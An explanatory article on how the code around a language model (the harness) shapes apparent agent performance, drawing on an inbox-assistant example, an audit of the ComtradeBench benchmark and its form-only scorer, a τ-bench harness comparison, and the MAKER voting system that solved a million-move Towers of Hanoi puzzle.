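# Small language models in agent demonstrations: what the surrounding code contributes

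## What the model does and what the code around it does

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software to carry out a task over several steps, such as repairing a program or answering a day's email. The model is the trained part, which takes in text and returns text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, determines when to call the model, what text to give it and what to do with the reply. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness", but warns that many terms in the field have no settled definition. Many researchers use "scaffold" instead of "harness".

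When an agent sends an email or gets tests to pass in a demonstration, nothing on the screen shows whether the model or the code around it (the harness) made the choices that led there. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, observe that leaderboards also often under-specify the harness, and typically rank coding agents by model name and pass rate, the share of tasks completed correctly. This omission matters most when the model is small and cheap. An impressive result may then mean that the model is more capable than people thought, or that a programmer solved the hard part in advance, and anyone who hopes to use the same model for a different job needs to know which.

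### One call, and the loop around it

A model call is one request to the model and its reply. Software converts the request into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. Each new token usually involves a weighted random draw, so the same request can give different replies. Once the reply is complete, the model stops and retains nothing from the call. The model also cannot open a file or send a message; it can only write out a proposal for such an action in an agreed format. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), distinguishes such a proposal from an executed action.

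*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex completes a task through repeated model calls. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness first builds the context, which is the text the model receives. The context contains general instructions, a list of available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's message. The harness then calls the model. The reply may be a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness parses that request, runs the command, appends the request and its output to the context, and calls the model again with the whole history, since the model has retained none of it. The cycle repeats until a reply contains a message for the user and no tool request. The harness then displays the message and returns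 control to the user.

A good harness checks a tool request after parsing it and before running it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists typical checks, such as whether the tool is known, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user needs to approve, and whether the file is inside the project. If a check fails, the harness can return the error to the model for another try or give up. On long jobs, a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the resulting text may exceed what the model can take in at once. When the history passes a set length, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter version. The model then loses any detail the shorter version omits, unless a tool fetches it again.

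In Codex the model picks the next command, but other systems leave it far fewer choices. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs the process. The two can look identical from outside. The difference is whether the model or the code around it makes the choices that success depends on.

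### What counts as small

Researchers usually measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but they do not agree on a cut-off for "small". *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a mobile app that generates word-game hints, sets it at under 3 billion. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) treats roughly 1 to 12 billion as the practical range for agents. Other papers use hardware as the criterion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also refers to consumer hardware, or even phones and edge devices.

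These thresholds are little help with the "mini" and "Flash" models that the large laboratories sell, because the laboratories seldom publish their size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* calls the two "our most capable small models yet" and describes them by speed, cost and test scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes model size. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The workable definition is therefore relative: a small model costs much less to run than the strongest models of its time. A commercial "mini" model can meet that definition and still be too large to run on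 any laptop.

### An inbox assistant, taken apart

In an invented example, a dental practice has an assistant for its email. A timer starts the program every five minutes. Fixed rules sort new mail by sender and keyword, sending invoices and newsletters to separate folders and messages about appointments to the next step. For each appointment message, the code fetches the patient's last three emails and the free slots in the calendar, and places both in the context with an instruction to offer the patient one slot. A small model then fills in a form with an address, a slot and a few sentences of text. A checker rejects the draft if a field is missing, the address is not the patient's, or the slot is not free. The program then calls the model again. After four rejected drafts, it leaves the message for the receptionist. If a draft passes, the code sends it and logs that the message has been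 answered.

A patient who writes at two in the morning to move a Tuesday appointment gets a courteous, correct reply within minutes, and the reply takes account of something she mentioned last month. To her, the assistant seems to have initiative, persistence, memory and attention to detail. The table shows which step in the program accounts for each of these, and what would happen if the practice removed the model and sent everyone the next free slot in a fixed sentence.

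| What the patient admires | Program step behind it | With a fixed sentence instead of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative: it acts without anyone asking | The timer | No change |
| Persistence: it keeps at a reply until it is right | The retry rule | Nothing to retry, since the sentence always passes |
| Memory: it recalls earlier emails | The lookup of past mail, and the log | The log still prevents double replies, but past mail goes unused |
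| Accuracy: it never offers a taken slot | The calendar lookup and the checker | No change |

The model can still interpret what the patient writes, which the fixed sentence cannot. If the patient writes "any day but Wednesday, and not before I've dropped the kids at school", keyword rules will probably fail, but a small model may well get it right. This is real ability with language, though much narrower than the four qualities in the table.

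Actual products work in a similar way. The agent platform OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, and its documentation gives inbox triage as a sample task. When the task list shows nothing due, the harness skips the model call. The chat history hides the timer's prompts and any replies that merely confirm that nothing needs attention, so a user scrolling back sees only the heartbeat replies that raise something, which appear unprompted. To save money, the documentation suggests running heartbeats on a cheaper model, and its example has 1 billion parameters. In the Hermes agent, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the scheduled prompt reaches the model as an ordinary user message, just as a person's request would.

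Real systems also use checkers, and small models especially need them. *Less Is More* reports that a large cloud model asked for JSON, a standard format for structured data, almost always returns valid JSON. A small model may add stray formatting marks around it, translate the field names into another language, stop partway through, or return a well-formed answer with the wrong values. A format check catches most of these faults but not wrong values, so the dental practice's checker also has to check values against the calendar.

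### Three ways a harness raises visible competence

A harness can let the model use ability it already has, give it more attempts, or do part of the task itself. The improvement looks the same to a viewer in each case, but it implies quite different things about the model.

Access to the calendar lets the model use an ability it already has. Without that access, even a strong model could not name a free slot. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, suggests a curve for how harness work affects results, as an intuition rather than a measured law. An agent with no loop, tools or memory produces no result, adding a few basic parts raises success steeply, and further work mostly improves safety and convenience. Raschka makes a related point about what the harness shows the model: "A lot of apparent 'model quality' is really context quality."

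A badly matched harness can also hide a model's ability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran one model, Kimi K2.7, through ClawMark, a set of 100 tasks based on multi-day workflows. The model averaged 70 points out of 100 in the OpenCode harness, 59 in DeepAgents, and 12 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI. Nearly all the runs in the two low-scoring harnesses ended normally, so someone who saw only those runs would have badly underrated the model.

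Code that lets a model try more than once can make it more reliable. Suppose the small model in the dental practice produces an acceptable draft 60% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four drafts passes is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. Real failures tend to repeat on the same difficult message, so the true gain would be smaller, and there is no gain unless something can tell a good draft from a bad one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports results for coding work inside Django, a Python web framework. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 39.62 when the harness allowed it ten steps and 63.51 when it allowed 75. The researchers concluded that the agent had mainly been running out of steps. But the model scored 66.57 with no harness, so the extra steps mostly made up for a handicap that the harness had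 imposed. A 7-billion-parameter model did better with the harness, scoring 5.85 without it and 24.51 with ten steps. Those two scores alone cannot show whether the smaller model gained from better access, from extra tries or from both.

The mail-sorting rules belong to the remaining category, in which the harness does part of the task. The practice could also have the code choose the slot, leaving the model to write a friendly sentence around it. Zhang and colleagues note that a harness with extensive task-specific support may improve performance by contributing part of the solution. Because that ability is in the code, a programmer would have to write new sorting rules if a law firm wanted the same assistant. A model that had been choosing sensible slots from a raw calendar itself could probably do the same with the firm's calendar.

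The boundary between the model's work and the code's is not always clear. A lookup that returns the whole calendar supplies information, while one that returns only the free slots also does some of the reasoning. Checking whether the model or the code chose the final slot usually makes the division clear, but this requires access to the code or the logs.

### Why one demonstration cannot separate them

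Three versions of the dental assistant could send the patient the same email. In the first, the model reads the full calendar and picks a slot on the first try. In the second, the model fails three times before the checker accepts its fourth draft. In the third, the code picks the slot and the model adds the greeting. Even an honest recording of the email arriving would not show which version sent it.

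Selection makes the evidence weaker still, since a demonstration is usually one run that somebody chose to show. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, but a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, so a presenter who records three runs will almost always have a success to show. When Zhang and colleagues ran the model MiniMax M3 four times on each of 45 software repair tasks, it solved 63% on average, but counting only the best run on each task raised the figure to 82%. An agent's closing message is also weak evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

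The choice of task can also affect the outcome more than the model or the harness does. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The model's share would probably be larger in a comparison that included much weaker models. Even so, a presenter who knows which tasks an agent can do can determine much of the outcome by choosing the task before recording.

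Separating the model's contribution from that of the surrounding code, or harness, requires three comparisons. A model swap changes only the model, a harness swap changes only the harness, and a no-model baseline attempts the same tasks using fixed rules or random choices instead of a language model. A full test runs all three comparisons repeatedly on tasks that were not chosen for their results.

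Changing the harness has affected some models much more than others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model's performance held up across eight harness configurations with the same settings and tasks, unlike Kimi K2.7's on ClawMark. Vats and Golev found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. For the dental practice, the cheapest of the three tests would be the no-model baseline, which means sending every patient the next free slot in a fixed sentence for a week and counting how many accept it.

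## A data-collection benchmark where a script without a model nearly tied the best agents

ComtradeBench is a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, for agents that collect data from an unreliable online service. In its builders' tests, a script that followed fixed rules and used no model scored 96.8 out of 100, while the two best models scored 97.5. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) announced in May that the benchmark's team, MateFin, had taken second place in a competition for new agent environments. Three of the five builders then audited the benchmark with new colleagues. In their paper, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found that the code around the model had been performing the task, and that the scoring did not distinguish real data from invented data.

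### Fetching records from a faulty service

A program generates the records, which imitate public trade statistics. An agent has three tools, one each for reading the task details, fetching a page of records, and submitting the finished data with a row count and a log of the work. Depending on the task, the service is designed to repeat records, mix in summary rows that would inflate any total, shuffle the pages between calls, or return a temporary error. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest within a limited number of requests. A number called the seed determines the records and the faults, so anyone can rerun a task and check a submission against the correct answer.

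In the original harness, ordinary code requested pages until there were no more, waited and retried after an error, deleted repeated records, dropped the summary rows, and assembled and submitted the result. The model filled in slots in a template, such as which query to run.

Because so little was left to the model, the scores barely depended on which model was used. Kimi (Moonshot V1-128k) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on each of the ten tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 97.2. On a task that spreads 2,345 records over several pages, Qwen and the ten-times-larger Llama-3.3-70B received identical scores for every seed. The clearest exception was a task in which the faults multiply as the agent makes progress. Low scores on that task were a large part of why GPT-5 averaged only 93.2 and Llama 89.3, although Llama's scores on it ranged from 18.7 to 97.5 across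 runs.

Before the audit, the builders interpreted these results as favorable to small models. The project's web page, *ComtradeBench*, called Qwen's score "7B parity" with the leading closed models and said the script's 96.8 confirmed that the tasks were solvable. The same page mentions that the agent loop "already retries faults mechanically", so a careful reader could have spotted the problem. Even the 0.7-point gap between the script and the best models probably had little to do with collecting data, since MateFin, in *ComtradeBench*, a shorter write-up of the project, attributes it to the models' more informative logs.

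The team had also tried to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using the benchmark's score as the reward. The model's average reward was 0.987 in the first round, which left it almost nothing to learn from.

### A scorer that graded the form of the report

The scorer awarded up to 100 points in six categories. The largest, worth 30 points, was correctness, which MateFin defined as "All expected rows present with correct field values". But the code compared the number of rows submitted with the number the agent reported submitting. Another 15 points, for robustness, depended on whether there was any mention of a retry in the log. No category compared the submission with the true records, although the seed made them available.

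To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave the scorer three prepared submissions for the 2,345-record task, each with a tidy log. The true records scored 0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equal number of invented records, with plausible values and made-up identifiers, also scored 0.987 and got the same points in every category. An empty file scored 0.648. They also paired correct records with a report that contradicted those records, which lowered the score by 0.398, whereas inventing the records had not lowered it at all.

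The builders had seen a symptom of this earlier. On a task with rate-limit errors, a version of Kimi with a short context scored 83.7, while the long-context version scored 95.7. The harness handled the errors in both cases, but with the short context, the record of the retry dropped out of the model's context before the model logged it.

The audit replaced this scorer with a standard measure, F₁ = 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of submitted records that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits only correct records but misses 30% of them has P = 1 and R = 0.7, and scores about 0.82, while an agent that submits only invented records scores 0.

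### Three levels of decision ownership

Decision ownership means whether the model or the harness makes a given choice that success depends on. Zhang and colleagues write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the harness and j the scorer. Leaderboards hold c and j fixed and present S as a measure of m. If the harness makes every important choice and the scorer checks only form, any two models that fill in the template equally well get the same S, and no analysis of the leaderboard can reveal a difference between them.

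The auditors built two more harnesses to vary ownership, and labeled the three levels L0, L1 and L2. At L2, the harness is little more than the loop and the three tools.

| Level | What the harness does | What the model decides | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Every step that the faults make difficult | Slots in a template | 0.893 | 0.932 | 0.975 |
| L1 | Turns the pages and writes the final file | Whether to retry or skip after an error | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
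| L2 | Runs the tool calls | Everything else, including writing out the cleaned records | 0.000 | 0.930 | 0.943 |

Scores can be compared only within a row because each level uses a different measure: the original score at L0, the share of records fetched at L1, and F₁ at L2. The same three models look fairly similar at L0, identical at L1, and very different at L2.

The audit's condition for reading a score as evidence about a model is D_claimed ⊆ D_model, which means the harness must leave to the model every decision the test claims to measure. ComtradeBench claimed to measure retrying, paging, removing duplicates, filtering out summary rows and submitting, but at L0 the model made none of these decisions. A benchmark that fails the condition can be changed so that the model makes the decisions, or its score can be relabeled as the performance of the whole system. Relabeling is reasonable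 because some users only need the system as a whole to work. For example, a dental practice buying an email assistant cares whether patients get a free slot and has no reason to mind if the code picks it.

L1 leaves the model only one of the five decisions, so it fails the condition for the benchmark's full claim. It meets the condition for a narrower claim about handling errors, yet it produced three identical scores. In 120 runs, the models always handled errors the same way and never chose to skip a page after one. A quirk of the simulated service, which overwrote some records with duplicates, also capped every score at about 0.83. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the requirement that the model's choice, A, must vary (Var(A) > 0), and that at least two choices must lead to different averages of the outcome, Y (E[Y | A = a₁] ≠ E[Y | A = a₂]). Running a few fixed rules beforehand, such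 as "always retry" and "always skip", can show whether the choice affects the outcome.

### Changing the harness and the scorer together

The auditors then tested whether they needed to repair both faults or only one. They ran seven models on the duplicates task, which has 25 true records, at L0 and at L2, with five seeds each. Qwen is missing because its provider was unavailable. Both scorers graded every run.

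| Harness and model | F₁ | Original scorer |
|---|---|---|
| L0, each of the seven models | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| L2, Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| L2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| L2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| L2, GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| L2, GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| L2, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| L2, GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Repairing only the scorer does not separate the seven models at L0, where they tie under F₁ just as they do under the original scorer. For each seed, all seven submitted character-for-character identical data because the harness had produced it. The data is perfect, so its F₁ score is correct, but the score measures the harness's work rather than the models'.

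Repairing only the harness separates the models, but the original scorer then grades them inaccurately. Llama gets 0.523 without submitting any correct records. Sonnet and GPT-5 both do the task perfectly, yet their scores differ by 0.180, more than the 0.154 between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which failed three runs in five. The original scorer still ranks all four perfect models above the other three. On this one task, the harness therefore obscured more of the difference between models than the scorer did, and the scorer's main error was to give different scores to models that performed equally well.

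The original scorer also gave a misleading result in the auditors' own experiment. They had predicted in writing that faults that escalate during a run would hurt agents more than constant faults of the same average intensity. In the planned experiment, GPT-5 showed a small effect in the predicted direction under the original scorer (0.011, p = 0.034), which was enough to confirm the hypothesis by the rule they had set. When the same runs were scored with F₁, the effect was practically zero.

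In a follow-up, the auditors limited the number of requests and lowered that limit partway through the escalating runs. All three models now fetched fewer records under escalation, losing between 0.046 and 0.087. A script that always retried lost more, 0.096, so the shrinking limit caused the loss and the models' choices reduced it.

### The spread when models make the decisions

The main comparison at L2 covered eight models and five tasks, with ten seeds per task. Average F₁ ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen, which had seemed to match the leading models at 97.2, completed none of its 50 runs.

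Some small commercial models held up much better than others. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's low-priced model, averaged 0.924 and never fell below 0.787. GPT-5 averaged slightly more, at 0.930, but one of its runs scored zero. Haiku might therefore be the better choice for a job that has to run every night, though the original leaderboard would not have shown this. GPT-4o-mini was much weaker. It handled temporary server errors in every run but failed the duplicates task in all ten.

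The larger GPT-4o also had trouble with the duplicates task. The auditors looked at full logs of 30 runs, and in every one GPT-4o began by requesting page 0, which the service rejected because its page numbers start at 1. In 14 runs, the model tried page 1 after three or four rejections, fetched everything, and removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16, it sent the same request four to nine times, gave up, and submitted an empty file with a note saying it had not been able to fetch the data. The task was supposed to test removing duplicates, but the result depended entirely on whether the model tried a different page number.

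The repeated requests were partly due to the service, which marked the rejection with the same "retry" flag that it used for temporary errors, so trying again was fairly reasonable. How a harness records failures may matter too, since the failed call usually stays in the context with its error message. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied this effect in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the increase came from keeping the text of the call in the context, and replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. GPT-4o is far larger than these models and was not in the study, so this is only a possible explanation. But the results suggest that even a very thin harness can make a small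 model more likely to fail.

### How to read the zeros

Even if the model contributed nothing to Qwen's 97.2, the fall to zero does not show that it could do nothing. L2 returns the decisions to the model, but it also requires the model to write out every cleaned record in its submission, at about 54 tokens per record.

On a task with 750 records, this chore made success impossible. A full submission would have needed about 40,000 tokens, but the auditors allowed 6,000, or 12,000 for the reasoning models, which capped F₁ at about 0.26 and 0.46 respectively. The best result was 0.127, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest model overall, scored 0.043. The auditors left this task out of the averages.

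The five tasks that did count have between 25 and 60 records, which fit easily within the limits, but Llama submitted empty data and Qwen never produced a valid submission. Zhang and colleagues attribute both failures to trouble handling the data, not to poor decisions about errors or duplicates. Their evidence for Llama is that it obtained about 83% of the records at L1. This is weak evidence because the harness turned the pages at that level and all three models tested got the same figure. Qwen was not tested at L1.

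Their explanation is still plausible, because exact copying is a known weakness of language models. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training rewards a low average error per token, which does not guarantee that every detail of a long output is right. Training a model to be helpful and concise may even encourage it to summarize. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* warns that models may make mistakes when copying large documents or complex data between tool calls. A sensible engineer would use code to transfer the records, so a model that fails only at copying might work well in a real product.

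Qwen's ability to make these decisions therefore remains unknown. Measuring it would take a harness that leaves the choices to the model without requiring it to do the copying. The auditors suggest letting models submit records in batches or submit only the identifiers, but they have not yet run either version.

### The validity card and a smaller probe of τ-bench

Zhang and colleagues sum up each benchmark they examine on a "validity card", which marks each check as pass, fail or not probed. The card ends with the strongest claim that the benchmark's scores can support. A claim about the model requires that runs can be repeated exactly, that the scorer separates correct work from incorrect work, and that the model itself makes the decisions in question. If only the last of these checks fails, the score describes a particular combination of model and harness. The original ComtradeBench supports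 a much weaker claim, that an agent fills in its report properly.

Scorers this poor seem uncommon. The auditors classified the scorers of nine benchmarks, running four and reading the source code of the other five. Only ComtradeBench graded purely on form. ToolBench, which has another language model judge the answers, could also accept a convincing made-up answer.

The auditors looked for evidence on harnesses in another benchmark, *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent follows a written policy to look up and change database entries, while a language model plays the customer. The benchmark's scorer passed the audit's main check by giving a successful run a 1 and the same run with one wrong database entry a 0.

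Even a scorer that checks real outcomes can still pass an agent that does nothing. Five of the 115 shop tasks count as solved if the agent takes no action. The problem is far worse in the airline tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of them and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing gets those right.

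τ-bench comes with four harnesses, so the auditors performed a harness swap. They ran three models in each harness on the same 15 shop tasks, once per task. GPT-4o solved 0.667 of the tasks in the "tool-calling" harness and 0.400 in "react", the largest change for any model. The ranking changed as well. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the "act" harness and came last in "react".

These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. A change of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15, and none of the three models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst harness (p-values ranged from 0.289 to 0.453). When the auditors repeated one combination with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, so chance alone can produce half of the largest change. The most consistent finding is that "react" was the worst harness for all three models. If the harnesses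 were equally good, the chance of the same one coming last for all three would be about 1 in 16.

In this sample, the harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance in results and the model for 0.8%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used a far larger set of coding tasks and found that the model accounted for more of the variance than the harness. The τ-bench probe gives a reason to report which harness produced a score, but it cannot show that the harness generally matters more than the model.

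## A million correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi from small models

In November 2025, the MAKER system used GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, to complete a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves without making a mistake. The original ComtradeBench harness left its models almost nothing to decide, but in MAKER every move came from the model's replies. MAKER's harness made each choice very small and queried the model at least three times for each answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) concludes that a task this long does not require a state-of-the-art reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

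### The puzzle and the cost of small errors

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. All the other disks have to move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then move again to get back on top of it. A stack of n disks therefore takes twice as many moves as a stack of n − 1, plus one for the largest disk. Since one disk takes one move, n disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

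Apple researchers had used the puzzle earlier in 2025 to test reasoning models. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), in which Cognizant announced MAKER, built by its own lab, Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions but failed completely beyond about eight disks, even with enough room to write out the answer.

Small errors that compound over many moves could account for much of such a decline. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing the 255 moves that eight disks require. With twenty disks, its chance is less than 1 in 10^4,500. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, models received an explicit algorithm for a ten-disk puzzle and had to give the first moves in a single reply. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate,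 which is evidence against a sudden failure of reasoning.

### One move per call

MAKER's harness has the model choose one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model outputs its move and the resulting position. The harness copies both into the next prompt and discards everything else, so the context stays about the same length from the first move to the millionth.

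Short calls alone may not be enough. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each call from the position the last one had reached. In ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks legally back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

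Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the failures partly to weak reasoning, and the aimless moves do suggest trouble with planning. But their harness had no way to catch a wrong move, so small errors would also have accumulated. MAKER differs from their setup in its model and prompts as well as its error correction, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the difference in results came from error correction.

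### Voting until one answer leads

MAKER relies on agreement between calls because, unlike the dental assistant, it has no checker for correct answers. The harness sends the model the same position several times, counts identical answers as votes, and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other.

To see how well this works, suppose each reply is right with probability p and that there is only one possible wrong answer, with probability 1 − p. Meyerson and colleagues treat this as the worst case, because in practice the wrong votes may be split among several answers. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing one by the other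 gives (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image that it loses, so these are also the odds for the vote as a whole. One answer must eventually win, which gives:

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A task with s steps succeeds only if every step does. If errors on different steps are independent:

P(task) = P(step)ˢ

The average number of votes follows from a similar argument. Each vote moves the right answer's lead by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. When the right answer nearly always wins, the lead has to reach k, which takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formulas give these results:

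| Chance that one reply is right (p) | Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect solution | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | No voting | Practically zero | 1 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 0.90 | 4 | Practically zero | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 99.7% | 11.3 |

A model that makes ten times as many errors can therefore complete the task with less than three times as many calls. For the better model, raising the required lead k from three votes to four makes success almost certain rather than unlikely, because each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per step by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 for that model.

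Longer tasks need few extra votes per move. Thirty disks take over a billion moves, about a thousand times as many as twenty, but at p = 0.99 the lead required for a 95% chance of success rises only from four to six. Weaker models need many more votes. At p = 0.6, a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle requires a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per move, or some 220 million calls in total.

The same mathematics explains why MAKER has each call return a single move. If a call returns a block of moves, two replies agree only when the whole block matches, and a long block is rarely entirely correct. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with p = 0.99 and a 95% target, requesting 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost of the whole job, and requesting 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000. These figures assume that every move is equally difficult.

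### Choosing a model and running it

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on random samples of single moves, for which they could compute the correct move in advance. The models included GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, the reasoning model o3-mini, and five open models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B, with 3.2 billion parameters, to Kimi-K2, with a trillion. Error rates varied by model, but some relatively small non-reasoning models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models. The rates also stayed stable as the number of disks increased.

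Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task, including voting, even though GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini had the lowest error rate. The open model gpt-oss-20B, with 20 billion parameters, was cheaper still. The team chose GPT-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B, which matters when a job needs millions of calls.

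GPT-4.1-mini needed a lead of k = 3 for a 95% chance of success. According to the formula, its error rate per move was therefore between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270. About 1 in 1,000 of its shorter replies was wrong. At that rate, one call per move would typically produce an error within the first few thousand moves, while a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution.

Every move in the full run was correct, and the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts. The run needed at least three calls for each of its 1,048,575 moves, or more than 3.1 million calls in total. The shortest reply in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the run probably produced at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

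This run is stronger evidence of reliability than a single success usually is, because it contains over a million separate decisions whose errors fit a formula chosen beforehand. It also used at least three model calls per move, so a fair comparison would have to give another agent the same advantage.

### Discarding suspicious replies

The harness also discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, and calls the model again. Early tests used a program that repaired common formatting faults. The full run used a stricter one, because a formatting fault was often a sign of faulty reasoning about the move as well.

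Length was a similar warning sign. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, GPT-4.1-mini treated disk 2 as free to move although it was underneath disk 1. This gave it three apparently legal moves where the procedure allows only one, and it went over the same options until it reached the 2,048-token limit. The harness set a cutoff of 750 tokens.

Long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Removing them helped by reducing errors that several calls shared. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the entire run. The actual number was much higher when the harness accepted long replies and repaired their format, and considerably lower when it discarded them.

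One move still needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model read the first disk on one list as the top one, so it tried to put disk 13 on disk 14 although disk 2 was on top of that stack. Two wrong answers in the sample replies contained this same illegal move, but one placed disk 13 at the beginning of the list and the other at the end. The harness compared the resulting positions as well as the moves, so it counted them as different answers. This was lucky, because comparing only the moves would have combined their votes against the correct answer.

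### When more votes do not help

Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer has a 16% chance of reaching a lead of four first. *DIANOIA* (2026), which studies how to combine answers from several model calls, makes the same point about majority voting when the chance of a right answer is below one half. A right answer with less than half the votes can still win, but only if the wrong votes are split so that no single wrong answer is as common.

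Voting works only if the correct move is the model's most common answer at every step. Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time overall, but its most common answer is wrong at ten of the 1,048,575 moves. Those ten moves barely affect the average, but adding votes at them makes failure more certain. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a related result for large groups of voters. As more members vote, the group's error rate falls to zero if their errors are independent, but levels off above zero if their errors are correlated.

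Meyerson and colleagues looked for such shared errors before the full run. They tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. The sample covered only about 1% of the puzzle, so it could easily have missed a handful of especially hard moves. The full run is stronger evidence, since the right answer eventually won even on the move that needed 18 votes.

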